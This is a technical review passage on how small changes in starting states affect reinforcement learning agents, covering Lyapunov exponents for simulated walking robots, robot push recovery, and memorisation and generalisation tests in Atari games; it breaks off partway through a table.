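With a λ of 0.16 and a reset every 10 steps, the distance grows from 0.0001 to about 0.0005 before each reset. Within a few resets, the copy usually lies in the direction of fastest growth, whatever direction it started in, so the average growth rate gives the maximal exponent.

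To estimate all the exponents, we need one copy for each dimension of the state, which means 18 for Young and Pugeault's walking robot. Without correction, all 18 differences would line up with the direction of fastest growth, so we use the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make them perpendicular again at each reset. We keep the direction of the first difference, then subtract from each later difference any part that points along the earlier ones.

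For example, suppose two perpendicular differences of length 1 have become (3, 4) and (2, 1). The first now has length 5. The part of the second that points along the first is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The growth factors are therefore 5 and 1, and the area between the two differences has grown by their product, 5. The method then scales both back to length 1 and continues. The average logarithm of the first factor is the largest exponent, the average logarithm of the second is the next largest, and their sum is the growth rate of the area.

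*Improved Matlab code for Lyapunov exponents of fractional order systems* (2026) replaces Gram–Schmidt with QR decomposition, which does the same job but is less affected by rounding errors when the differences point in nearly the same direction. Skokos reports that researchers largely stopped comparing full simulations and turned to equations that describe how an infinitely small difference evolves, because these are more reliable. Young and Pugeault use actual shifts of 0.0001, chosen to be tiny without causing numerical precision errors. They reset the shifts every 10 steps for 1,000 steps and average over 20 starts. In their tests, the estimates had settled by that point.

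A finite run cannot distinguish a very small exponent from zero. If a gap grows by its original size at every step, its growth is linear and the true exponent is zero. After 1,000 steps, however, the gap is 1,001 times its original size, so the estimated exponent is ln(1,001)/1,000, or about 0.007. An estimate of 0.16 is far above this level, but an estimate of 0.01 would need a longer run to confirm.

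### How long until the difference is large?

Setting d × exp(λt) equal to a size D gives the time for a difference d to grow to D:

t = ln(D/d)/λ

Young and Pugeault measured a λ of roughly 0.16 for a walking robot. At that rate, a difference grows from d = 0.0001 to D = 1 in 9.21/0.16, or about 58 steps. Replacing λ with ln L, from the worst-case bound, gives the shortest possible time.

| Initial difference | Steps to reach 1 at λ = 0.16 | Steps to reach 1 at λ = 0.02 |
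| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 29 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 58 | 461 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 115 | 921 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 230 | 1,842 |

Because of the logarithm, measuring the start more precisely extends the forecast very little. At a λ of 0.16, ten times the precision adds only 14 steps. The starting difference in the last row is about the size of a rounding error in standard computer arithmetic for numbers near 1, so two simulations of the same start on machines that round differently could follow unrelated paths after about 230 steps.

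*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. When λ is 0.16, this is about 6 steps, but a difference grows only 2.7-fold in that time. If the starting state is known to within 0.0001, forecasts stay useful for much longer, so the logarithmic formula gives a better estimate of the horizon.

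The formula gives an average, so some runs will separate earlier and others later. The choice of D also matters, because a robot's state mixes metres, radians and speeds. A difference of 1 radian per second in a swinging leg may be harmless, while a difference of 1 radian in the angle of the torso probably means the robot has fallen.

### From trajectories to the return

Harder and Peitz's condition for a Lipschitz return, gamma × L below 1, has a counterpart for the average rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the return is Lipschitz at a starting state if gamma × exp(λ) is below 1, which means that λ is below −ln(gamma). If λ is above −ln(gamma), they prove only Hölder continuity, with an exponent of

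−ln(gamma)/λ

This is Harder and Peitz's exponent with the average rate λ in place of the worst-case rate ln L.

The exponent follows from the formula for the separation time. The two runs earn similar rewards until the gap reaches its full size D, after which their rewards may be unrelated. At that point, the share of the total discounted weight still to come is gamma^(ln(D/d)/λ), which equals (d/D)^(−ln(gamma)/λ). With a gamma of 0.99, a λ of 0.16 and a shift of 0.0001, the runs separate after 58 steps, with 56% of the weight still to come.

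In this example −ln(gamma) is about 0.01, so λ is 16 times too large for the Lipschitz guarantee. The Hölder exponent is 0.063, so halving the bound on the change in return requires a shift about 60,000 times smaller (2^(1/0.063)). The Lipschitz guarantee would hold only if gamma were below 0.85, and the agent would then plan only about seven steps ahead.

A function with such a low exponent can be a fractal, meaning its graph stays jagged however far one zooms in. The theorem only limits how rough the return can be, so Young and Pugeault claim more than it proves when they describe the return as a fractal whenever λ exceeds −ln(gamma). For example, if the reward is the same in every state, the return is constant however chaotic the motion, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also use the limited one-number system discussed earlier to show that the exponent cannot be improved in general.

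The guarantee for small exponents also requires the dynamics and the policy to be locally Lipschitz, which excludes contacts that make the next state jump and policies that jump between actions. The proof also assumes that the gap never exceeds some fixed multiple of d × exp(λt). Measuring a low average growth rate doesn't establish this bound. If the multiple is large, the return can be Lipschitz and still very steep.

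### Shifted starts and altered weights

Much of the research on jagged returns changes the network's weights and keeps the starting state fixed. Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for this case, with the same Hölder exponent as in their results above for changes in the starting state. The two cases are related because a small change in the weights alters the first action, which shifts the next state, and the loop then enlarges that shift like any other. Unlike a change in the starting state, which disturbs the system only once, a change in the weights disturbs it at every step.

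Wang and colleagues varied the weights in all their robot experiments. They drew the weights of a small network at random, moved them by tiny amounts and recorded the return over 1,000 steps. On the inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the return changed smoothly. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, it became more jagged as gamma rose. They estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43 for the acrobot at a gamma of 0.9, based on how quickly the variance of the return shrank as they sampled weights closer together. Because the networks were untrained, the results show that jagged return landscapes exist in standard tasks, but not how a trained policy responds to a shifted start.

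*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows how much feedback can help by comparing simulated robots that follow a fixed list of motor torques, one per time step, with robots controlled by a network that reacts to the state. For the fixed lists, the return as a function of the torques became more jagged as runs lengthened from 1 to 20 seconds. For the networks, the return as a function of the weights had a single, almost round peak. A fixed list cannot correct an early deviation, so in the one-number system it would leave the growth factor at 1.2.

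The return can be jagged at a small scale and still form a round peak at a larger one. Wang and colleagues changed the acrobot's weights in steps of a ten-millionth, and roughness at that scale can disappear in a plot of the whole peak.

### Out of step or out of the gait

The states of two walking robots can be far apart even when both are walking well. Suppose both repeat the same stride, but one is half a stride ahead. When one has its left foot forward, the other has its right foot forward, yet they earn the same reward per stride.

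In a perfectly regular, stable gait, a small deviation from the cycle, such as leaning slightly too far forward, dies away. But a robot that starts one time step ahead in the cycle stays one time step ahead. Because this difference neither grows nor shrinks on average, its exponent is zero. Skokos notes that any continuous-time system that does not settle at a resting point has at least one zero exponent. Two rhythms with slightly different speeds drift apart, but this drift doesn't produce a positive exponent because the gap grows linearly, not exponentially. For example, two frictionless pendulums whose periods differ by 1% are fully out of step after about 50 swings.

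A positive exponent therefore implies some irregularity in the gait. The length and timing of the strides vary slightly, and small differences in this variation grow exponentially until the two robots are out of step by an unpredictable amount, though both may still walk well. Young and Pugeault's state also includes the robot's horizontal position, so the two count as separating if one gets ahead of the other, even if their movements match. If the reward varies within a stride, the two robots' rewards at each time step will differ too, although their totals may be almost equal.

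In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) examined how simulated robots leave their gait. They kept the starting state fixed and instead changed the trained policies' weights by a single training update. For each of ten failure-prone policies per task, they compared a run that earned close to the average return with one that earned less than half the most common return.

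In nearly all the pairs, both robots at first collected reward at almost the same rate, until the failing one made a sudden misstep and earned little or nothing more. On one task, a two-legged walker had the same gait as its successful counterpart until just before it fell, which ended the episode. On another, where a mistake does not end the episode, a running robot got stuck in a position that earned little, though it sometimes recovered. Rahn and colleagues deliberately selected failures, so the comparison shows how failures unfold but not how common they are. It also involves altered weights rather than altered starting states, but a shifted start could lead to the same kind of misstep.

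The two effects can combine. Suppose an irregular gait has a 0.1% chance of a misstep at each stride. Two robots that start 0.0001 apart soon take unrelated sequences of strides, and each has a 39% chance of falling within 500 strides. It is then practically impossible to predict which starts lead to a fall. The risk of a fall depends on how much error the gait can tolerate, while the exponent measures how quickly the robots get out of step. If the gait never comes close to a misstep, the same exponent therefore has almost no effect on the total reward.

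To tell whether two robots are only out of step or one has left the gait, we could compare each state of one robot with all the states the other passes through within a stride, ignoring horizontal position. If a close match always exists, the robots are only out of step. If the closest match suddenly becomes poor, one of them has left the gait.

A fall can change the return abruptly. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that ending an episode when a humanoid falls introduces additional discontinuities. The size of the drop depends on when the robot falls and whether the return is discounted. A robot that earns the same reward at every step and falls at step 300 of 1,000 loses 70% of its undiscounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses only about 5% of its discounted return, so an agent trained on that return has little incentive at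 the start of an episode to avoid such a fall.

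## How sensitive are policies trained on simulated robot tasks?

In trained walking robots, small differences in the starting state usually grow, but their growth rate poorly predicts how well a policy performs or how often the robot falls. The most detailed measurements come from Young and Pugeault, who estimated Lyapunov exponents for seven tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. In Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target. In the two Cartpole tasks, it pushes a cart to balance a pole, and in one of them it must first swing the pole up. In three other tasks, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run. In the last, a "cheetah" with one front and one back leg has to run.

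They trained policies with the algorithms SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on trajectories the model predicts. For each task and algorithm, they trained three policies from different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other chance events in training. They then switched off all randomness, shifted 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked how the gap between the original and shifted trajectories grew over 1,000 steps.

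On Pointmass and the Cartpole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so nearby trajectories converged. Dreamer V3 had small positive exponents on these tasks, and its trajectories circled within a high-reward region without converging. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, a combination that Young and Pugeault classify as chaotic.

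| Dreamer V3 | Average return (maximum 1,000) | Maximal exponent per step | Steps for a gap of 0.0001 to reach 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | 283 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 370 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 618 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 55 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 57 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 68 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 273 |

The exponent per second is 3.4 for the cheetah and 5.4 for the running walker. Per step, the cheetah's exponent is only a quarter of the walker's, partly because its steps last 10 milliseconds instead of 25.

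With no motor commands, the maximal exponent was zero on every task, so the growth comes from the policy and the robot acting together. A zero exponent doesn't indicate good control, because a walker without motor commands collapses and lies still, and any remaining gap between trajectories then stays the same size.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) added a simulated humanoid and a different algorithm, PPO. They again trained three policies per task, but measured the exponents from 100 starting states.

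| Task | SAC return | SAC exponent | PPO return | PPO exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 976 | 0.066 | 961 | 0.046 |
| Walker Run | 759 | 0.084 | 656 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 | 0.065 | 84 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid Walk | 920 | 0.192 | 28 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 | 0.206 | 12 | 0.010 |

An earlier study, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found that some simulated systems were sensitive to the starting state and others were not. It averaged the exponents over policies from three algorithms, so its results describe the tasks better than they describe the individual policies.

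### A torso tilted by 0.0005 degrees

To show what a positive exponent can mean in practice, Young and Pugeault ran a SAC policy for Walker Walk with the walker's torso initially tilted by 0.0005 degrees either way. This tilt moves a point one metre from the hip by about 9 micrometres. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps, or 1.25 seconds, and their total rewards varied considerably.

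A second test varied the size of the shift but kept its direction fixed. The total reward went up and down erratically, and some shifts reduced it severely even though the policy did well on average. This shows that a tiny shift can sharply reduce the reward for at least one policy, but the test doesn't measure how common such starts are.

They also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms on Pointmass and the Cartpole tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose states separated on those tasks. A pole can wobble unpredictably while the reward at each step stays almost the same. The reward exponent was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks.

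A positive reward exponent means the rewards at a given step become hard to predict, but the totals may still be similar. If an episode contains 25 strides and the reward for each varies independently by 10%, the total varies by only 2%. A much larger spread in the totals suggests some runs include a fall or a long stumble.

### Does chaos make a policy fragile?

Young and Pugeault argue that a policy with a positive exponent is not a robust controller because it cannot correct even a tiny change in the state. But Dreamer V3 averaged 973 out of 1,000 on Walker Stand, the task where its exponent was highest. If that is an ordinary mean, at most 5.4% of episodes scored below 500, because each of those lost more than 500 points and the average loss was 27.

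However, the average may hide failures. In their graphs of returns, Young and Pugeault use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. If they calculated the average of 973 the same way, nearly a quarter of the episodes could have ended in a fall without affecting it.

A low exponent doesn't show that a policy is good. PPO's exponents on the three humanoid tasks were about 0.01, but it scored less than 100 on all of them. A humanoid that has fallen over and barely moves can have a low exponent.

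Comparing policies on the same task is more informative. Young and Pugeault also trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on diverging trajectories, then added noise to every sensor reading. On Walker Stand, the penalty reduced the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, but performance under noise did not improve. On Cartpole Swingup, the penalty raised the exponent from 0.015 to 0.024, yet performance under noise improved. A lower exponent therefore did not accompany greater robustness to noise on these two tasks, although three policies per task is a small sample.

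The humanoid provides some evidence for a link between instability and poor performance. Young and Pugeault's 2026 paper reports that SAC's unstable movements often made the humanoid fall. Fine-tuning the Humanoid Walk policies for stability cut the exponent from 0.192 to 0.003, but raised the return only from 920 to 940. These returns are interquartile means, so they could miss a larger reduction in rare falls.

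A walking robot can also be chaotic without falling. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) examined a simulated two-legged robot trained on flat ground without disturbances. The robot walked for 250 gait cycles, or about two minutes, without falling or settling into a repeating pattern. The paper judged the gait chaotic because it never settled into a pattern, and did not calculate a Lyapunov exponent.

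In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated walker that settled into a regular gait but fell after small disturbances.

Both cases are possible because the exponent does not measure how far a robot can stray from its gait and still recover. For example, a robot that corrected every deviation below a centimetre but fell after any larger one would have a negative exponent.

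### Forward position, timing and units

The measured state of the walker and cheetah includes their forward position, which standard versions of these tasks leave out of the policy's input. If either robot starts 0.1 millimetres further forward on flat ground, it makes exactly the same movements and stays 0.1 millimetres ahead. The exponent for this direction is therefore zero, so the maximal exponent for these robots can't be lower than zero, however well they walk. Young and Pugeault still count a value of zero as stable. Forward position can't explain an exponent of 0.16, because a gap in this direction does not grow by itself.

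Young and Pugeault suggest that chaos arises because the reward leaves parts of the state unconstrained. In Humanoid Walk, for example, the reward depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the arms can swing irregularly without directly reducing it. This explanation fits the negative exponents of SAC and TD3 on the simple tasks, where the reward favours staying in one place. But Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on the same tasks, so it can't be the whole explanation. Freedom to move allows chaos but isn't enough to cause it. The irregular movement may do little harm if it is confined to parts of the body that don't directly affect the reward.

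Two robots can also drift out of step while both walk well. To ignore differences in timing, researchers can record the state once per stride, such as whenever the left foot lands. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) explains how to test a repeating gait's stability this way. The test calculates the factors (eigenvalues) by which small deviations grow or shrink from one stride to the next, and the gait is stable if they all have magnitudes below 1. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a deviation halves every stride, even if the robot never gets back in step with its undisturbed copy.

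The 2019 study of the two-legged robot recorded states in this way, just after the foot hit the ground, and still found no repeating pattern, so timing alone did not explain the robot's irregularity. Learned policies can also produce regular gaits. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018), a policy set the parameters of a conventional walking controller, and the robot converged to a repeating cycle. Young and Pugeault's exponents don't separate timing from other differences, so it would be useful to measure their policies once per stride.

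The distance between two states mixes metres, radians and speeds, so the exponents can depend slightly on the choice of units. Measuring some coordinates in units 100 times smaller can change the overall growth of a gap by at most a factor of 100. Over 1,000 steps, this changes the exponent by at most ln(100)/1,000, or about 0.005, which could matter for an exponent near zero but not for one of 0.16.

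The small number of seeds is a more serious limitation. For SAC on Walker Stand, the 2026 paper gives an exponent of 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.012 to 0.075. Young and Pugeault calculated such intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling their existing results. If they resampled the three seeds, the interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the three values, and that range has only a 75% chance of containing the true median. Training more policies could therefore change which algorithm looks more sensitive on a given task.

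### Training from varied starts

In earlier work, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested policies from starting states unlike those used in training. The policies worked only near the path they had been trained on. The walker could not get up after a fall, and a swimming robot could not turn back when its heading changed. The researchers attributed this fragility to the standard benchmarks, which start the robot in nearly the same pose every time and end many tasks when it falls.

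These policies were much simpler than deep networks. Some were linear, so their average action changed in proportion to any shift in the state, and others added only a fixed layer of random features. A policy can therefore be fragile even if it doesn't react abruptly to small changes in the state.

The team then varied the starts, for example by sometimes placing the walker on the ground or turning the swimmer. They also adjusted the rewards and stopped ending episodes after a fall. They tested the policies by pushing a walker and a hopping robot for half a second and turning the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, then measuring how far each robot travelled. Policies trained from varied starts did best, although training included no pushes. For the walker and hopper, they outperformed policies trained from a narrow range of starts with episodes that also continued after a fall, so that change does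 not explain the whole improvement.

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of starting states used in training and tested each policy from 100 new ones. In their Thrower task, a robot arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies with the starting state. In some tests, they multiplied the starting state by a constant, and in others they added noise to every reading. Returns closer to zero are better.

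| Starts in training | Normal starts | Starting state × 20 | Starting state × 100 | Noise with variance 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 | −115 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 | −106 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

Training from five starting states worked nearly as well as training from 100, and multiplying the starting state by 20 made almost no difference. Noise in the policy's readings hurt performance much more, and extra training starts helped less against it. The sizes of the two disturbances aren't comparable, but the results show that a policy that copes well with shifted starts can still cope badly with false readings.

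More complicated tasks needed more starting states in training. When Zhang and colleagues added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 training starts left a gap between training and test returns. In the Acrobot task, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, about 10 starts were enough.

All these returns are averages over starting states that are not close together. They show that a policy works across a range of starting states, but it could still fail from a few that are close to successful ones.

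### Similar returns, different risks

Rahn and colleagues, who compared the failing and successful gaits in the previous section, also measured how often such failures occur. They evaluated 600 policies trained with TD3, SAC and PPO on a four-legged robot. For each policy, they made 1,000 alternative training updates and ran every updated version from the same starting state. They calculated the share of versions that earned less than half the most common return.

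This share was close to zero for some policies but roughly 10% for others with similar average returns, so average return is a poor indicator of how close a policy is to failure. Of two hopping robots, the one with the riskier policy had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster, while the other hopped upright and more reliably.

The researchers repeated the test from other states the robot had visited in training, to check whether the problem was specific to one start. The failures still occurred, which shows that these policies were vulnerable from many states. The test doesn't measure the effect of a small shift in the start, because the weights changed in every comparison.

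The training method also affects how much a policy's weights can change before the policy fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) randomly changed the weights of policies that had solved simple control and grid-world tasks, and measured how large the changes had to be for half the altered copies to fail. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of it, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure.

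### Can the starting state stop mattering?

*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) claims that an agent's performance can become independent of how it is initialised, which seems to contradict these results. Its method, MaxDiff RL, rewards the agent for moving through varied states, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus rewards varied actions.

Berrueta and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can reliably find nearly optimal policies for the MaxDiff objective will eventually perform nearly optimally from any initialisation. Their argument relies on ergodicity, meaning that the long-run average along one trajectory equals the average over many trajectories.

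In the main MaxDiff experiment, a three-link robot learned to swim. Ten MaxDiff agents trained from different random seeds performed almost identically. The same planning method without the bonus also did well on average, but its results varied much more between seeds. This experiment mainly tests how consistently an algorithm learns, whereas Young and Pugeault tested how a trained policy responds to a shifted starting state.

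The two claims are also compatible in principle, because a system such as x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) can be both chaotic and ergodic. Starts at 0.3000 and 0.3001 typically lead to unrelated values after about 13 steps, but from almost every start, the long-run average of x is 0.5. Ergodicity concerns averages over time, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) explains, so it doesn't make two individual trajectories stay close.

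The guarantee applies only in the long run, while an episode may last 1,000 steps. If the bonus is too large, the agent varies its behavior at the expense of the task. The swimmer's performance dropped sharply once the bonus passed a critical level. Ergodicity fails if the robot can enter a state it can't leave. Berrueta and colleagues show this with a four-legged robot that can flip onto its back. When it had to learn in one continuous run, its results varied more between seeds than the swimmer's. A walker that falls and can't get up has the same problem, so its starting state can still determine its total reward.

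### Recovery from pushes

Like a shifted start, a sudden push changes the robot's real state, but by much more than 0.0001. Many recent legged robots recover from such pushes. *ADP* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid by suddenly changing its velocity by 3 m/s in one of four directions, and the robot recovered in 91.4% of trials. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot recovered from sudden velocity changes of up to 5 m/s along each horizontal axis. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot stumbled after each of three kicks but did not fall.

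Robots can also reach the same result from very different starting positions. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid stood up in 93.4% of 10,000 trials that began with it squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Most failures occurred when its limbs got trapped against the ground and it couldn't stand up in time.

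The same robot used its ankles to absorb pushes of 50 to 100 newtons, moved its hips at 100 to 200 newtons, and took a step at 200 to 300 newtons. Near 200 newtons, a slightly stronger push could make it step instead of staying in place, but either response can keep it standing.

None of these studies reports Lyapunov exponents, so they don't show whether the robots were chaotic. A robot counts as recovered once it resumes standing or walking, even if it doesn't return to the trajectory it would otherwise have followed.

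How often a robot recovers from a disturbance can depend on its controller. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) added a learned policy to a conventional controller for a four-legged robot, and average survival over a range of disturbances rose from 50% to 77%. *iGPC* (2026) pushed a humanoid standing near a rail, changing its velocity by 2.5 to 3 m/s. The humanoid fell in 40% of trials when its policy used only the legs, compared with 17% when the policy could also use the rail as a handhold.

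The change from recovery to failure can be abrupt. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid had to stay upright for 20 seconds while it was pushed in a random direction for one second every five seconds. The baseline policy succeeded in every trial at 30 newtons, in 45% at 40 newtons and in none at 50 newtons. A small difference in the robot's state is therefore unlikely to matter at 30 newtons but could decide whether the robot falls at 40.

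## What happens when game-playing agents start from slightly altered positions?

Simulated robots usually start with small random offsets, but many video games start the same way every time. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to train agents on its games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the same sequence of actions therefore always had the same outcome. An agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without using the screen images.

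### Testing for memorisation

A program called the Brute keeps a tree of the histories it has tried, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In one early evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Researchers have introduced several ways to expose agents that memorize action sequences. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30. That gives at most 31 different starts, so a program like the Brute can learn a sequence for each. Human starts place the agent in positions taken from a person's game. These positions are more varied, but the game is still deterministic after that. Human starts also make scores harder to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

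Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. At every step there is a fixed chance, usually 25%, that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a plan has 20 actions that each differ from the one before, the chance that they all take effect on time is 0.3%. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares the Brute with DQN on five games:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
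| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores hardly changed with sticky actions, so it wasn't just replaying a sequence. But the agents in that test had also trained with sticky actions, so the results show that DQN can learn without exact repetition, but not how an agent trained in the deterministic game would respond to randomness for the first time. An older experiment with a different kind of agent came closer to testing that. Agents trained without randomness did much worse once the game became slightly random, while agents trained with some randomness coped better but scored lower in the deterministic game.

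Sticky actions have since become a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for training such agents, found that sticky actions typically lower scores but preserve the ranking of the two agents it compared.

### Atari scores from human starts

Two well-known papers report scores from both no-op and human starts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) introduced Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The paper's human starts were 100 positions per game from an expert's play. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined Double DQN with five other improvements. The table gives median scores across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score.

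| Paper and agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| van Hasselt and colleagues: DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| van Hasselt and colleagues: Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| Hessel and colleagues: DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Hessel and colleagues: Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Hessel and colleagues: Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Hessel and colleagues: Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

In the 2015 figures, DQN loses half its score when it starts from positions taken from human play. We can't attribute the whole drop to the starting positions, because the no-op games lasted up to 5 minutes and the human-start games up to 30, and the two DQN scores come from different earlier papers. In the 2017 figures, which cover 57 games instead of 49, DQN loses about a seventh of its score.

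Hessel and colleagues tested the same trained copies of Rainbow from both kinds of start, and interpreted the gap in scores as a measure of how much an agent has overfitted to its own trajectories. By that measure, Rainbow overfitted more than DQN, because it lost a larger share of its score (31%). Rainbow's score from human starts was still more than twice DQN's. Part of the gap could also exist because human starts leave fewer points to win, as in Pong.

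### Three classes of state

A human start can differ from the usual one in many ways at once, so a low score doesn't show what confused the agent. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by changing one thing at a time. They first divide the states of a game into three classes:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent encounters when it plays from its usual start.
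- Off-policy states are those it does not normally encounter, although some other way of playing would lead there.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no way of playing can lead to from the usual start.

(In the formal definitions, a state counts as reachable only if some policy encounters it with more than a small fixed probability.)

For example, suppose an agent starts halfway up the left edge of a grid and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the top left corner, even though the corner is a valid square and an agent placed there could reach the goal.

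In each class, Witty and colleagues judge an agent by how close its estimate of a state's value is to the return it actually gets and by how close that return is to the best possible.

### One filled line segment in Amidar

Witty and colleagues chose Amidar, a game in which the player moves along a grid of lines and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. The researchers built their own version, Intervenidar, so that they could change the board, the enemies and the player's position before play began. They trained an improved version of DQN on the normal game, which always started in the same state.

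In the main example, one of the 88 segments was filled in before the game began, and everything else was left unchanged. The agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten, even though the board was slightly closer to complete. Normal play can't reach this state, because the enemies start moving when the game does and would have left their starting positions by the time the player could fill that segment.

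The full experiment used five kinds of change. To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each one. The table gives these agents' rewards as a percentage of the baseline agent's reward.

| Change before the game begins | Reward of an agent trained with the change |
| --- | --- |
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place away from enemies | 90% |
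| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The original agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. The difficulty of the altered games can't explain these failures, because four filled segments are less than 5% of those on the board, and agents trained with these two changes reached 77% and 90% of the baseline. The result for removing enemies is harder to interpret. Removing them should make the game easier, so the 14% probably means that training went badly.

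The team also tested off-policy states in three ways. The agent took over after 100 to 900 steps from a human player or from a differently trained agent, or it resumed its own game after 10 or 20 random actions. Episodes were consistently longer than those starting from unreachable states, and the agent's value estimates were more accurate. From both off-policy and unreachable states, however, the agent overestimated how well it would do. From its usual start, its estimates had small errors and were too low about as often as too high.

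Witty and colleagues found a possible cause in the network's last hidden layer. They compared the values there with those produced by training states, and the agent did worst in states whose values were furthest from any produced in training. Changing a few pixels can therefore move these values far from those produced in training, even if a person would barely notice the change.

All the agents were variants of DQN playing one game, so the results don't show that every later method is as fragile. Witty and colleagues (2021) emphasise this focus on DQNs in the journal version.

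### Is it fair to test unreachable states?

The training objective doesn't reward an agent for playing well from states it can never reach. An agent that stored the best action for every reachable state in a table would play the normal game perfectly. It would have no entry for an unreachable state, but that would hardly be a fault in its training.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero chance of leading there from a starting state used in training. Any state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable, so a policy that plays optimally from all reachable states will play optimally from any new reachable start, but not necessarily from an unreachable one.

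Witty and colleagues consider the unreachable test valuable for the same reason. Only unreachable states let us distinguish an agent that has learned how the game works from one that has visited every state and remembers what to do. An evaluator without the training records also can't know which reachable states an agent has practised on, but can be sure that it has never encountered an unreachable one.

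It seems fair to expect reasonable, though not perfect, play after a change like the filled segment, because the agent had seen thousands of partly filled boards and only the combination of that segment with the opening positions was new. Standing still was a poor response. The failure doesn't matter if the game always starts the same way, but it would matter for a robot, which never starts in exactly the same state twice.

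Reachability is also a poor measure of how demanding a test is. The board with one filled segment is unreachable but nearly identical to the usual start, whereas a reachable board late in the game may be unlike any the agent has seen. A better criterion is whether the agent could succeed from the new state at all.

### Taking over from another agent

To make sure that success is possible, evaluators can start the agent in a state from which another agent went on to succeed. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) does this with simulated robots instead of games. It calls a state controllable if the state lies on a high-return trajectory with enough time remaining.

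The experiment used 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four training methods. Each agent took over in the middle of the other agents' best runs and had to keep going without falling. The table shows how often agents failed when they took over from agents trained with the same method.

| Robot and method | Failures from the agents' own states | Failures after taking over |
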